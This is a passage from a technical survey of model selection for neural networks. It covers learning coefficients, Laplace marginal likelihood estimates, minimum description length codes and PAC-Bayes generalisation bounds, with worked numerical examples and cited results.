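n × E[WAIC] ≈ E[WBIC] − λ(log n − 1) + ν

E is the average over possible training sets. The singular fluctuation ν is β/2 times the total variance in WAIC's penalty, measured here at β = 1/log n. The variance of the total training loss across the WBIC samples also gives an estimate of λ, so one round of sampling is enough for both criteria.

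The shortcut is less accurate than computing WAIC directly. The error in its total can grow like √(log n), while WAIC's total correction to the training loss stays bounded, so with enough data the error could exceed the correction. Hayashi and colleagues leave numerical experiments to future work.

### Estimating the learning coefficient of a trained network

Neither criterion can explore all the weights of a large network. In 2023, Edmund Lau, Daniel Murfet and Susan Wei proposed restricting the calculation to the neighbourhood of the trained weights w*. The local learning coefficient is the exponent λ for the volume of good weights near w*. Their estimator rearranges the formula behind WBIC:

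λ̂ = (average total training loss near w* − total training loss at w*) / log n

The average is again over a distribution with β = 1/log n. Stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics samples from it by starting at w* and taking many small steps. Each step follows the gradient from a small batch of images, adds random noise and includes a pull back towards w*. If the example network's average loss rose by 0.5 nats per image during sampling, the total rise would be 25,000 nats and λ̂ would be about 2,300. The loss of a regular model of the same size would rise by 108 nats per image.

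The estimate can go wrong in several ways. If the pull is too weak or the steps are too large, the sampler moves to weights with a different λ. If it takes too few steps, it covers only part of the neighbourhood and the estimate is too low. Training usually stops before reaching an exact minimum, so the sampler may reach weights with a lower loss than w*, which can make λ̂ negative. Lau's group checked later estimates against deep linear networks, which have no activation functions and whose coefficients are known exactly. No such check exists for an ordinary image classifier. Hayashi and colleagues describe the practical implementation and convergence of this kind of sampling in neural networks as open questions.

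Even with perfect sampling, λ̂ would be inaccurate at realistic sample sizes. For a·tanh(bx) with 50,000 examples, when the true function is zero, the average rise in expected loss corresponds to a λ̂ of about 0.40 instead of 0.5, because the log log n term is still far from negligible. There is no reason to expect the limit to be any closer for a network with a million weights. The estimate may still be a useful measure of how many directions matter near the trained weights, but λ̂ log n should not be treated as an accurate marginal likelihood.

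Real training also differs from sampling a posterior because it stops after a limited number of steps. Ohzeki (2026), in *Non-Equilibrium Model Selection via Finite-Time Thermodynamics*, proposes a version of WBIC for this case. Repeating a noisy training procedure many times gives a distribution of final weights. Ohzeki writes this distribution as if it were a posterior for some modified loss, then applies Watanabe's theory to that loss. The resulting learning coefficient depends on the optimiser and the training time as well as the architecture, and it need not rise or fall steadily during training.

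This could distinguish two networks that have the same marginal likelihood but differ in how easily training finds good weights. Ohzeki says that the step from endpoints to a modified loss is a modelling choice, not a theorem about arbitrary training procedures, and reports no experiments. The modified loss is also unknown in practice, because it depends on the density of endpoints in a space with as many dimensions as the network has weights. Ohzeki suggests estimating local learning coefficients around sampled endpoints, but this would bring back the same sampling difficulties.

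### Laplace estimates for deep networks

David MacKay took another route in 1992, and used Laplace's approximation for neural networks without dropping the terms that BIC leaves out. Suppose the prior on each weight is Gaussian with mean zero and precision δ (the inverse of its variance), which has the same effect as weight decay. Let s₁, s₂ and so on be the curvatures of the total training loss in perpendicular directions. The penalty is then

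½ δ‖w‖² + ½ log(1 + s₁/δ) + ½ log(1 + s₂/δ) + …

With δ = 1, a direction of curvature 100 adds 2.3 nats to the penalty, and one of curvature 0.01 adds 0.005. A completely flat direction adds nothing, whereas under BIC it would add 5.4 nats. The approximation still treats the likelihood as a single Gaussian bump, but the prior keeps flat directions from making the integral infinite.

As with Takeuchi's criterion, the full curvature matrix is too large to compute. *Scalable Marginal Likelihood Estimation for Model Selection in Deep Learning* (Immer, Bauer and colleagues, 2021) uses approximations that ignore interactions between layers, or even between individual weights. In the example network, a layer with 316 inputs and 316 outputs has about 100,000 weights, and one of these approximations replaces its curvature matrix of ten billion entries with two matrices of about 100,000 entries each.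 The simplest approximation, which keeps only the diagonal, worked well in the paper's experiments, although MacKay had dismissed it as "no good".

Immer and colleagues also adjusted the prior precision of each layer during training to increase the estimated marginal likelihood, which roughly doubled the training time. They used the estimates to rank about 40 networks on each data set. On CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, the networks were convolutional and residual, with widths from 2 to 64 and depths from 1 to 110. The rank correlation between the marginal likelihood and test accuracy was 0.97 on both. On FashionMNIST, a set of small images of clothing, it was 0.69, probably because the marginal likelihood was often higher for a much smaller network than for a slightly more accurate one.

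The estimates are also of a plausible size. For a residual network on CIFAR-10, the better approximation gave a negative log marginal likelihood of 0.72 nats per image. That is well below the 2.3 nats from giving all ten classes equal probability, and not far above the test loss of 0.60. The diagonal approximation gave 0.88 for the same architecture. For a plain convolutional network, the better approximation gave 0.97 and the diagonal one 1.36. Changing the approximation can therefore matter as much as changing the network, so comparisons between networks are meaningful only if they all use the same approximation.

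### When the marginal likelihood disagrees with test error

Lotfi, Izmailov and colleagues (2022), in *Bayesian Model Selection, the Marginal Likelihood, and Generalization*, object to this use of the marginal likelihood even when it is calculated exactly. The marginal likelihood measures how probable the training data were under the prior, but someone choosing a network wants to know how well it predicts after training.

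We can see the difference by splitting the log marginal likelihood into one term per example:

log p(D) = log p(D₁) + log p(D₂ | D₁) + log p(D₃ | D₁, D₂) + …

Each term in the log marginal likelihood is the score for predicting one example after learning from those before it. The last terms resemble a test of the trained model, but the first ones count equally and come from a model trained on almost no data. Fong and Holmes show in *On the marginal likelihood and cross-validation* that the log marginal likelihood is equivalent to holding out every possible set of examples, of every size, and averaging the scores. Much of that average therefore comes from models trained on only a fraction of the data.

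When an unknown mean is estimated from many measurements, making an already wide prior 100 times wider lowers the log marginal likelihood by 4.6 nats but barely changes the predictions. Lotfi and colleagues also constructed a case in which the model that predicts worse has the higher marginal likelihood. They generated 100 noisy points from a curve made of nine frequencies and fitted models with three and nine frequencies. The larger model predicted better after about 50 points, but the log marginal likelihood was 53.8 for the smaller model and 28.9 for the larger. On average, the marginal likelihood was higher for the smaller model until there were 297 points. Using a prior under which higher frequencies tend to be weaker removed the problem.

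For networks, they compared 25 convolutional and residual architectures on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, following the set-up of Immer and colleagues but giving every network the same fixed prior precision. At a precision of 100, the Laplace estimate correlated positively with test accuracy. At 0.1 and 0.001 the correlation became increasingly negative, although the precision had little effect on accuracy. This may be because, in MacKay's formula, lowering the prior precision δ from 100 to 0.001 increases the penalty by as much as 5.8 nats for every direction of high curvature, and larger networks tend to have more of these directions.

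This does not contradict the correlation of 0.97, because Immer and colleagues had tuned a separate prior precision for each layer. When Lotfi and colleagues did the same, they also found a positive correlation. But when they tuned a single precision for the whole network, the correlation was negative among the convolutional networks. They conclude that there is no general recipe for how much of the prior to tune, so a good ranking in one experiment does not guarantee a good ranking in another.

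Some of the disagreement comes from Laplace's approximation rather than from the marginal likelihood itself. The approximation describes only one peak of the likelihood, and a network's likelihood has many. *A Primer on Bayesian Neural Networks* (2023) calls this a main criticism of the method. For instance, reordering the units in a hidden layer leaves the function unchanged, so each peak has many copies. In the example network, with nine hidden layers of 316 units each, leaving out the copies from reordering alone would underestimate the log marginal likelihood by up to 0.27 nats per image. Wider layers produce more copies, so the error also affects comparisons between architectures.

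Lotfi and colleagues propose a partial remedy, the conditional marginal likelihood, which leaves out the terms for the early examples. For the two frequency models, dropping the first 85 or so terms reversed the ranking. For the image networks, the conditional version correlated positively with test accuracy at every precision they tried. The largest convolutional networks were exceptions because they were overconfident, and calibrating them improved the correlation.

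Kirsch (2023), in *Bayesian Model Selection*, replies that the conditional version can fail for the same reason as the original. One model may start with a prior that suits the data, while another comes closer to the truth once it has enough examples. If the data run out before the second model overtakes the first, or soon afterwards, the sum of the later scores can still wrongly favour the first. Kirsch shows this on a simple regression problem with binary outcomes.

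Immer and colleagues wanted to choose models without setting aside validation data, and the conditional version partly gives up this advantage. It trains on one part of the data and scores the model on the rest, much as a held-out test does. It can still be useful for using gradients to tune thousands of hyperparameters, which ordinary cross-validation cannot do.

### What transfers to trained networks

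BIC is as easy to compute for a network as AIC, but it fails the other three tests. Its derivation assumes a regular model and far more examples than parameters. Its penalty of 108 nats per image is uninformative, and like AIC it favours smaller networks even when larger ones predict better.

Watanabe's theory allows redundant parameters, but it describes a fixed model with unlimited data, and its exact conditions exclude ReLU networks. Singular BIC works for small models whose learning coefficients are known. WBIC and WAIC need only samples from a posterior, but these are hard to obtain for a large network. WAIC is better suited to prediction, but it scores an average over many networks, whereas most users train one. The local learning coefficient is the part of the theory that people can apply to a single large network. It gives a rough measure of the network's effective complexity, which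 depends on the sampler's settings.

Laplace estimates of the marginal likelihood are practical for networks with millions of weights and can give values of a sensible size. They ranked image classifiers very well when the prior precision was tuned separately for each layer, but in the wrong order when it was fixed at a low value.

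## Minimum description length: encoding a network and its data

Minimum description length (MDL) selects the model that lets a sender transmit the data in the fewest bits, including whatever the receiver has to be told about the model. For a residual network on CIFAR-10, Immer and colleagues estimated a negative log marginal likelihood of 0.72 nats, or 1.04 bits, per image. If the estimate is right, a sender could transmit the 50,000 labels in about 52,000 bits to someone who already has the images, compared with about 166,000 bits when treating all ten classes as equally likely.

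### Why a probability distribution is a code

Suppose a sender transmits a series of labels, each of four possible kinds, using the codewords 0, 10, 110 and 111. The receiver always knows where one label ends and the next begins, because no codeword is the start of another. Kraft's inequality, from Leon Kraft's 1949 thesis, limits how short the codewords in such a prefix-free code can be. If their lengths are l₁, l₂ and so on, then

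2^(−l₁) + 2^(−l₂) + … ≤ 1

To see why, we can read each codeword as the start of a binary fraction. The codeword 10 covers every number that begins 0.10, which is the interval from ½ to ¾. A codeword of length l covers an interval of width 2^(−l). In a prefix-free code these intervals cannot overlap, so their widths add up to at most 1. Conversely, if a set of codeword lengths satisfies the inequality, the corresponding intervals fit side by side between 0 and 1, so a prefix-free code with those lengths exists.

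Codelengths and probabilities are therefore interchangeable. A codeword of length l corresponds to a probability of 2^(−l), and an outcome of probability p can have a codeword of −log₂ p bits, rounded up. The four codewords above suit labels with probabilities ½, ¼, ⅛ and ⅛. A sender who encodes a whole data set as one message rounds only once, so rounding adds at most one bit, as Blier and Ollivier (2018) note in *The Description Length of Deep Learning Models*.

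The inequality also means that no code is likely to compress random labels by more than a few bits. At most one labelling in 2ᵏ can have a codelength k or more bits below the uniform code's 166,000 bits, so the chance of saving 20 bits on random labels is at most about one in a million, whatever network and training method the code uses. A network can fit random labels perfectly, but the bits needed to describe the network almost always cancel the saving.

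### Sending the weights first

In a two-part code, the sender transmits the network's weights and then the labels, which are encoded using the network's predicted probabilities. At 32 bits per weight, the example network's weights take 32 million bits, almost 200 times as many as sending the labels without a network.

Most of those 32 bits are unnecessary. Suppose the sender rounds a parameter to the nearest point on a grid of spacing h. Naming the grid point takes about log(1/h) nats, plus a constant for the parameter's range. Rounding also makes the predictions worse. If s is the curvature of the average loss, a rounding error of e raises the total loss over n examples by ½nse², and e² is h²/12 on average. The total cost is

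log(1/h) + nsh²/24

which is smallest when h = √(12/(ns)). The best spacing shrinks like 1/√n, because n examples determine the parameter only to about that precision. Naming the grid point then costs ½ log n nats plus a constant, and rounding costs half a nat. For a regular model with p parameters, the total is (p/2) log n plus terms that do not grow with n. This is the BIC penalty, which Rissanen reached from codelengths.

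For the example network, it comes to 7.8 bits per weight, or 7.8 million bits in total, which is still 47 times as many bits as it would take to send the labels directly.

### Bayesian and variational codes

A Bayesian code gives the data their marginal likelihood as a probability, so it takes −log₂ p(D) bits. Since nobody can calculate this exactly for a large network, a variational code replaces the posterior with a simpler distribution β over the weights. Sender and receiver agree on a prior α beforehand, and the codelength is

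KL(β‖α) + average log-loss of the labels under weights drawn from β

The KL divergence is the average number of extra bits needed to encode draws from β with a code designed for α.

In 1993, Geoffrey Hinton and Drew van Camp explained how a real message could be this short, using an argument now called bits-back. The sender has another message to transmit anyway, and uses its bits in place of coin tosses to draw weights from β. The sender transmits those weights at high precision with a code based on α, followed by the labels. The receiver, who now has all the training data, repeats the training to find β and works out which bits produced those weights. These bits are part of the other message, so subtracting their number from the number used to send the weights leaves the KL divergence.

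For example, suppose the prior α for a weight is a Gaussian with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and β has mean 0.5 and standard deviation 0.1. Encoding the weight then takes 2.8 bits. If β is the same as α, it needs no bits. For the example network, the code could be shorter than sending the labels outright only if the average were below 0.17 bits per weight.

The variational code is never shorter than the Bayesian one. The difference in length is the KL divergence from the true posterior to β, which is zero only if β is the posterior.

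### Normalised maximum likelihood

The normalised maximum likelihood code, which Yuri Shtarkov introduced in 1987, does not need a prior. It gives a data set D the probability

max p(D | w) / [sum of max p(D′ | w) over all possible data sets D′]

where each maximum is over the parameters w. The numerators alone add up to more than 1, because different data sets have different best parameters. The more data sets a model can fit well, the larger the sum.

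For ten tosses of a coin with an unknown probability of heads, the sum is 4.66. Every sequence therefore takes log₂ 4.66 = 2.2 bits more to encode than it would with the best probability for that sequence. No other code has a smaller worst-case excess. In regular models, the excess is again (p/2) log n plus a constant.

Like Rademacher complexity, the code is useless for a network that can fit any labels. For every possible labelling, some setting of the weights gives each label a probability close to 1, so all the numerators are close to 1. Each of the 10^50,000 possible labellings then gets about the same probability, and the codelength is about 166,000 bits for both true and random labels.

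### Prequential codes

A prequential code transmits the labels without transmitting the weights. The sender encodes the first label with an untrained model, both sides train on that label, the sender encodes the second label with the updated model, and so on. Both sides use the same training procedure and random seed, so they always have the same model.

Ten coin tosses are enough to show the calculation. Before each toss, the model predicts heads with probability (heads so far + 1)/(tosses so far + 2). Suppose the fourth toss is a tail and the rest are heads:

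| Toss | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome | H | H | H | T | H | H | H | H | H | H |
| Its predicted probability | 1/2 | 2/3 | 3/4 | 1/5 | 4/6 | 5/7 | 6/8 | 7/9 | 8/10 | 9/11 |
| Bits | 1.00 | 0.58 | 0.42 | 2.32 | 0.58 | 0.49 | 0.42 | 0.36 | 0.32 | 0.29 |

The total is 6.8 bits, compared with 10 for a model that assumes a fair coin. If the model had used the raw frequency of heads, it would have assigned heads a probability of 1 after three tosses, and the tail would have taken infinitely many bits to encode. Overconfident networks have long prequential codes for the same reason.

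The probabilities multiply to 1/110, which is also the marginal likelihood for nine heads in ten tosses. The prequential and Bayesian codes have the same length here because this prediction rule is the Bayesian one for a uniform prior. A network's predictions come from ordinary training instead, so its prequential code can be longer or shorter than its Bayesian code.

The prequential regret is the codelength minus the total log-loss of one fixed set of parameters, usually the best in hindsight, on the same data. For the ten tosses, the best fixed probability of heads is 0.9, which gives a log-loss of 4.7 bits, so the regret is 2.1 bits. In regular models, the regret is also about (p/2) log n, so there was no obvious reason to expect a prequential code to be much shorter than the others for networks.

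### Codelengths of image classifiers

Blier and Ollivier compared codes for the training labels of MNIST and CIFAR-10 in 2018, when variational codes were the traditional choice for networks. For the first two kinds of two-part code below, they took published results and counted only the weights:

| Code | MNIST, kilobits | Test accuracy | CIFAR-10, kilobits | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
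| Uniform | 199 | 10% | 166 | 10% |
| Two-part, pruned or quantised weights | over 400 | 98.4% | over 14,000 | 93.3% |
| Two-part, random subspace | over 9.3 | 90% | over 93 | 70% |
| Variational | 22 to 24 | 96% to 98% | 89.0 | 62% to 67% |
| Prequential | 4.10 | 99.5% | 45.3 | 93.3% |
| Prequential with switching | 4.05 | 99.5% | 34.6 | 93.3% |

The random-subspace code restricts training to a small number of random directions in weight space (290 for MNIST and 2,900 for CIFAR-10). The sender and receiver can both generate these directions from a shared seed, so the sender transmits only the position along them.

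On MNIST, the prequential code needed 2.1% as many bits as the uniform code. The variational code also compressed the labels, but the networks that gave the shortest variational codes were small and predicted worse. Blier and Ollivier could not explain why the variational method compressed so poorly, given that it minimises code length. The optimisation may have been imperfect, treating the weights as independent Gaussians may have approximated the posterior badly, or the exact Bayesian code may itself be long. Changing the prior made little difference.

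Even the prequential code was inefficient at first. On CIFAR-10, the best network predicted better than chance after about 1,000 labels, but it took 5,000 to make up for its bad early predictions. Switching reduces this loss by encoding each block with whichever model predicts it best. The sender must also transmit the choice of model, but this takes very few bits. Switching between copies of one network trained for different lengths of time worked almost as well, at 34.9 kilobits.

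Bornschein, Li and Hutter (2022), in *Sequential Learning of Neural Networks for Prequential MDL*, reduced the codelengths further, to about 3.0 kilobits for MNIST and 31.9 kilobits for CIFAR-10. The gain on CIFAR-10 is large compared with the original prequential code but modest compared with switching. For ImageNet they reached 2.8 million bits, compared with 4.8 million previously and about 13 million for the uniform code.

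Earlier researchers retrained the network from scratch at a few points in the sequence, but Bornschein and colleagues trained one network continuously, mixing each new batch with earlier examples. To avoid holding all the data in memory, their program reads the stored sequence from several positions at once and occasionally moves one of them back to the start, which gives a nearly random sample of past examples. A single extra parameter adjusts the network's confidence after each batch. Continuous training usually gave shorter codes for the same amount of computation. But on CIFAR-100 with a large compute budget, retraining from scratch did better, probably because networks that start from weights fitted to less data tend to generalise worse.

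They also showed a case where codelength distinguished between networks with similar test error. Each image contained three overlapping digits, one red, one green and one blue, and the label was always the red digit. After 100,000 examples, networks that saw all three colours predicted about as well as networks that saw only red. But the codelength was about 430 bits shorter for the red-only network, mostly because of the first 2,000 examples. Codelength counts early predictions as much as late ones, which helps someone who wants to know which inputs matter but is a weakness for someone who only wants the best trained classifier. Lotfi and colleagues found the same weakness in the marginal likelihood.

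### What the codelength depends on

The total code length for a network depends on the order of the data, unlike the total for the coin tosses, so a fair comparison uses the same order for every candidate or averages over several orders.

Retraining less often makes the code longer. If the coin model made its first five predictions at ½ and updated only once, after the fifth toss, the total would rise from 6.8 to 7.4 bits. Blier and Ollivier retrained after 10, 20, 40 and so on up to 40,960 images. The sizes of these training sets add up to about 82,000 images. If each run makes the same number of passes, the whole calculation therefore takes less than twice the computation of a single training run on all 50,000.

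The training method affects code length as much as the architecture does. On ImageNet, a 101-layer residual network had a shorter code than a 50-layer one when both used automatically chosen settings, but the 50-layer network had the shortest code of all after manual tuning.

The sender and receiver must also agree on the training program, and published codelengths leave out the bits needed to describe it. This is reasonable when comparing networks that share most of their software, since naming one of 1,000 settings takes only 10 bits. The omission matters more when the program already contains information about the data. Researchers have spent years adapting image networks to CIFAR-10, and the codelength doesn't count what they learned from it. It leaves out even more when training starts from a pretrained network.

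### Two-part codes for singular models

The rectangular grid that leads to (p/2) log n is wasteful for a network, because many grid points give almost the same function. Urdshals, Lau and colleagues (2025), in *Compressibility Measures Complexity*, construct a two-part code that avoids this. Sender and receiver agree on a finite list of distributions, chosen so that every distribution the model can produce is within a KL divergence of ε from one on the list. The codeword for a listed distribution has length

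log(volume of all parameter settings / volume of settings within ε of that distribution)

so a distribution that many settings produce has a short codeword. If ε is proportional to 1/n, the code's redundancy, meaning its excess length over a code that uses the true distribution, is

λ log n − (m − 1) log log n

plus a term that stays bounded. Here λ is the learning coefficient and m its multiplicity, so this is Watanabe's penalty again.

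For the model a·tanh(bx), with 10,000 examples and a true function of zero, 5.6% of the parameter settings are close enough to the truth, so specifying one of them takes 4.2 bits. The regular model with two parameters needs 13.6 bits. The theorem assumes that the model contains the true distribution and that no outcome's probability falls below a fixed minimum. Nobody could write out the list of settings for a large network.

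Urdshals and colleagues connect this code to ordinary quantisation, which rounds each weight to one of a few levels. They compare the volume of one cell of the resulting grid with the volume of the region around the trained weights where the loss rises by at most ε. For a network with d weights, this suggests each weight needs about (λ/d) log₂(1/ε) bits. The argument is informal, because a cell can have the same volume as that region and still extend beyond it.

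They tested the idea on the Pythia language models, which have 14 million to 6.9 billion parameters and were all trained on the same text in the same order. At several points in training, they looked for the smallest number of levels that kept the rise in loss below 0.5 nats per token. Models with a higher estimated λ needed more levels, and linear fits had an R² of at least 0.98 after they excluded some checkpoints. The relation was looser for factorisation, which replaces a weight matrix with a product of smaller ones. For the largest model, it flattened late in training.

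The close fits are weaker evidence than they seem, because each line follows a single model through training and both quantities generally rise as training continues. Plotting the number of levels against training time gives similar curves. A rise of 0.5 nats is also large for a theory about very small ε. Urdshals and colleagues could not sample reliably at the theoretically correct temperature, and they acknowledge that their estimates of λ depend on the sampler's settings and probably differ from the true values.

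### Separating what a network learned from noise

A prequential codelength includes both what the network had to learn and the randomness in the labels that no model could predict. Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, separate the two by subtracting the final model's test loss:

excess description length = prequential codelength − n × test loss per example

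If the coin in the example really lands heads 90% of the time, the model's final estimate of 10/12 has a test loss of 0.50 bits per toss. The excess description length is then 6.8 − 5.0 = 1.8 bits.

Regret measured against the final weights subtracts the training loss instead, which makes it misleading for a network that memorises. With random labels, the training loss can end near zero, so the regret is at least about 166,000 bits even though the network has learned nothing that helps with new images. The excess description length is about zero if the network's predictions on new images stay uniform, and negative if memorisation makes it overconfident. Donoway and colleagues prove that the excess description length cannot be negative on average if no training step is expected to raise the loss on new data.

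The paper aims to distinguish fine-tuning that teaches a language model a new ability from fine-tuning that brings out one it already has. A few examples may be enough to show the model which of its existing abilities to use, while learning a new ability may require examples of many separate concepts. If there are 100 equally common concepts, it takes about 520 random examples on average to see them all, and the information gained per example can rise until then. These arguments come from simplified models of learning, and the paper leaves the experiments to a companion study.

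Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, use codelength to compare data sets instead of models. They choose the program with the shortest expected two-part code among those that can assign probabilities to the data within a fixed computing time. The length of that program is the data's epiplexity, and the expected length of the data given the program is the time-bounded entropy. The time limit matters for data such as the output of a good pseudorandom generator. A short program can produce this output, but no fast program can predict it, so almost all of its information counts as random.

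In practice, Finzi and colleagues search only over neural networks. Their simpler estimate of the program's length is the area between the training loss curve and the final loss. This estimate is a heuristic because it subtracts one upper bound from another, and the difference need not be a bound.

Their more rigorous estimate uses requential coding, which Qiu, Finzi and colleagues (2026) describe in *Requential Coding*. A prequential code must reproduce the exact training data, so it keeps growing with every unpredictable example even after the network has stopped learning. In requential coding, a student network generates candidate training batches from its own predictions, and a teacher network, usually one that is training on real data, selects one. The receiver can generate the same candidates from a shared random seed, so the sender transmits only the number of the selected batch. This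 takes about as many bits as the KL divergence between teacher and student, and almost none when they agree.

The length of this code does not depend directly on the number of parameters. Qiu and colleagues found that among language models with the same loss, larger ones had much shorter codes. Using the code to send a network could be impossibly slow, but calculating its length takes only about 2.3 times the computation of ordinary training. The code describes the student, which is close but not identical to the teacher.

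With this method, Finzi and colleagues estimated that web text has more epiplexity than chess games or small images. Over 99% of the information in the images was random detail. They also trained models on chess games written in two ways, with the final position either after the moves or before them. Putting the position first made the games harder to predict but gave a higher epiplexity, and the resulting model was better at judging who was winning. They caution that high epiplexity does not guarantee better results on any particular task, since a model may learn things that are irrelevant to that task.

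### Predicting which features a network uses

*A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues, 2026) uses two-part codes to predict when a network will switch from a simple rule to a more accurate one. Suppose a rule based on colour takes 100 bits to describe and leaves 0.6 bits to encode per label, while a rule based on shape takes 1,100 bits and leaves 0.4. The colour rule gives the shorter total code for fewer than 5,000 examples, and the shape rule does for more.

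Marty and colleagues tested this by training networks to classify handwritten digits as high or low. The digit's shape, its colour and a small watermark each gave information about the answer. The researchers estimated the description length of each rule from the prequential code of a network that could use only that feature. They then trained other networks on all the features together and recorded the training set size at which the networks' main feature changed. Across different settings, the predicted and actual sizes had a correlation of 0.976, although the networks switched gradually.

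The experiment mainly shows that the speed at which networks learn each feature alone predicts which feature they use when several are available. It does not show that networks minimise codelength, because the estimated codelengths come from those learning speeds. The experiment also shows that a bias towards short descriptions can help or harm. With little data, the networks relied on colour, an unreliable shortcut. In a second set of experiments, they relied on shape with moderate amounts of data but switched to the watermarks with more, and then did worse on images where the watermarks no longer matched the labels.

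### What transfers to trained networks

All four codes remain valid for singular models, because Kraft's inequality applies to any probability distribution. Only the formula (p/2) log n requires a regular model. A prequential code also does not need independent examples from a fixed distribution.

A two-part code with 32-bit weights is easy to compute but uninformative. Normalised maximum likelihood is infeasible to compute for a large network and would not compress the labels. Variational codes are practical and can be informative, but they favour small networks that predict worse. The prequential code is the most useful of the four. It takes little more computation than ordinary training, and it gives much shorter codelengths than the uniform code for networks with far more weights than images.

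Code length gives a reasonable but imperfect ranking of networks. In the ImageNet experiments with automatically chosen settings, deeper residual networks had both shorter codes and lower test error. But an older convolutional design had a shorter code than a small vision transformer, despite its higher test error (36.8% versus 31.7%).

A prequential code measures a training procedure rather than a particular set of weights, so calculating it for a finished network requires the data and the training method. Quantisation requires only the weights and some data to measure the loss, but the resulting codelength still grows with the number of parameters.

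## Generalisation guarantees from short descriptions

A short description of a trained network also limits how far its error on new data can exceed its training error, because only a few predictors can have short descriptions. A VC or Rademacher bound gives the same limit on this gap for every function in the hypothesis class, whereas a bound based on description length is tighter for functions with shorter descriptions.

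### The Occam bound

Suppose we fix a prefix-free code for predictors before seeing the data, and consider one predictor with a K-bit description. By Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result about averages, the probability that its true error exceeds its error on n independent examples by more than ε is at most exp(−2nε²). Choose ε so that this probability equals δ × 2^(−K):

ε = √((K ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / (2n))

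By Kraft's inequality, the values of 2^(−K) over all predictors sum to at most 1. The probability that at least one predictor exceeds its own ε is therefore at most δ. So with probability at least 1 − δ, the bound holds for every predictor at once, including whichever predictor training returns.

A predictor that makes no training errors has a better bound. If its true error is e, it gets all n examples right with probability (1 − e)ⁿ, and the same argument gives

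e ≤ 1 − exp(−(K ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / n)

For 50,000 images and δ = 5%, the two formulas give:

| Description length | Bound on the gap | Bound on the true error with no training errors |
|---|---|---|
| 32 million bits (32 per weight in the example network) | 15 | 100% |
| 117,000 bits | 0.90 | 80% |
| 36,000 bits (4.5 kB) | 0.50 | 39% |
| 1,440 bits (180 bytes) | 0.10 | 2% |

To be informative, the bound needs a description of the example network that uses a small fraction of a bit per weight.

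### Replacing the code with a prior

A code that gives a predictor K bits corresponds to a prior probability of 2^(−K), so any prior distribution fixed in advance can take the code's place. With real-valued weights, however, a continuous prior gives each exact setting a probability of zero. PAC-Bayes bounds, which David McAllester introduced in the late 1990s, avoid this by using a randomised predictor that draws its weights from a distribution Q each time it makes a prediction. With P for the prior, the following holds with probability at least 1 − δ for every Q at once:

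average true error ≤ average training error + √((KL(Q‖P) + ln(2√n/δ)) / (2n))

Both averages are over weights drawn from Q. The KL divergence replaces K ln 2 and is the number of nats the variational code uses to describe the weights. A weight with no effect on the output can keep its prior distribution and add nothing to the divergence.

The proof starts with a single predictor, for which the average of exp(2n × gap²) over possible training sets is at most 2√n. The prior P does not depend on the data, so the same limit holds when we also average over predictors drawn from P. By Markov's inequality, the average over P exceeds 2√n/δ for at most a fraction δ of training sets. A standard inequality limits the average of any quantity under Q to KL(Q‖P) plus the logarithm of the average of its exponential under P. Applying this to 2n × gap² gives the bound for all training sets outside that fraction.

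Q may depend on the training data in any way, but P may not.

### The first informative bounds

In *Computing Nonvacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep (Stochastic) Neural Networks*, Dziugaite and Roy (2017) obtained error bounds well below 50% for networks with up to 2.4 million weights, trained on 55,000 MNIST images to separate the handwritten digits 0 to 4 from 5 to 9. They first trained each network in the ordinary way. They then placed a Gaussian distribution around the trained weights, with a separate variance for each weight, and adjusted the centre and variances by gradient descent to minimise the PAC-Bayes bound. The prior was a Gaussian centred on the random initial weights, so only the change during training added to the KL divergence.

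The randomised networks had a measured test error of about 3%, and the bounds on their error ranged from 16.1% to 22.3%. For a network with 471,000 weights, the KL divergence was 5,144 nats, or about 0.016 bits per weight. The same method applied to random labels gave a KL divergence of 201,131 nats and, correctly, a vacuous bound.

The bounds did not rank the networks well. The network with the lowest test error, 1.3% before randomisation, had a bound of 20.1%, while one with a test error of 1.8% had the lowest bound. The guarantee also covers only the randomised network. The original network lies near the centre of the distribution, but a low average error does not prove that its own error is low.

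### Compressing a trained network

Arora, Ge and colleagues (2018), in *Stronger generalization bounds for deep nets via a compression approach*, started from the trained network and looked for a smaller one with nearly the same outputs. If the smaller network has q parameters with r possible values each, and no output on the training set changes by more than γ, its true error is at most about

(share of training examples on which the original's margin is at most γ) + √(q log r / n)

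up to a constant factor in the second term. They found that trained networks tolerate such changes well. When they added noise to one layer of VGG-19, a 19-layer image network, the noise shrank as it passed through later layers. The spectral-norm bound assumes the worst case, in which each layer amplifies an error as much as it can.

Their compression method relies on this tolerance. It stores each weight matrix as its inner products with random matrices chosen before training, which produces errors that resemble random noise. One layer with 2.36 million weights had an effective parameter count of about 23,000. Another layer, with 590,000 weights, was not compressed, as its effective count was 3.5 million. Arora and colleagues give figures for seven layers, which total about 4.2 million effective parameters even without constants and logarithmic factors. The bound is therefore vacuous for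 50,000 images, although it is many orders of magnitude smaller than the norm-based bounds they calculated for the same network.

This guarantee again covers only the substitute. *Compression Implies Generalization* (Grønlund, Høgsgaard and colleagues, 2021) later extended it to the original network, without reducing the effective parameter count.

*Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds at the ImageNet Scale* (2018) gave the first non-vacuous bound for ImageNet, using standard tools for compressing networks. It limited the error of a 358 kB compressed network to 96.5%. The paper estimates that a size of 30 kB would make the bound practically useful for a network with 10% training error and 30% test error. This is consistent with the Occam formula, which for 30 kB and about 1.3 million images gives a gap between training and true error of at most 26 percentage points, and so a true error of at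 most 36%.

### Training in a small random subspace

It is easier to describe a network briefly if training only ever considers networks with brief descriptions. Lotfi, Finzi and colleagues (2022), in *PAC-Bayes Compression Bounds So Tight That They Can Explain Generalization*, restricted training to a random subspace, as in one of the two-part codes for image classifiers. The weights are

θ = θ₀ + Pw

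where θ₀ is the random initialisation, P is a fixed random matrix and w is a short list of trainable numbers, the only part that needs describing. Lotfi and colleagues round each entry of w to one of a few levels, which they learn during training, and give common levels shorter codewords. The description also includes the levels, the number of dimensions and any other settings they tuned, so they can search for the best combination without invalidating the bound.

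For MNIST, this reduced the description from the 6.23 kB of the 2018 method to 0.38 kB. The table gives upper bounds on the error rate, with 95% confidence:

| Data set | Best earlier bound, prior chosen without data | Lotfi and colleagues, prior chosen without data | Lotfi and colleagues, prior trained on part of the data |
|---|---|---|---|
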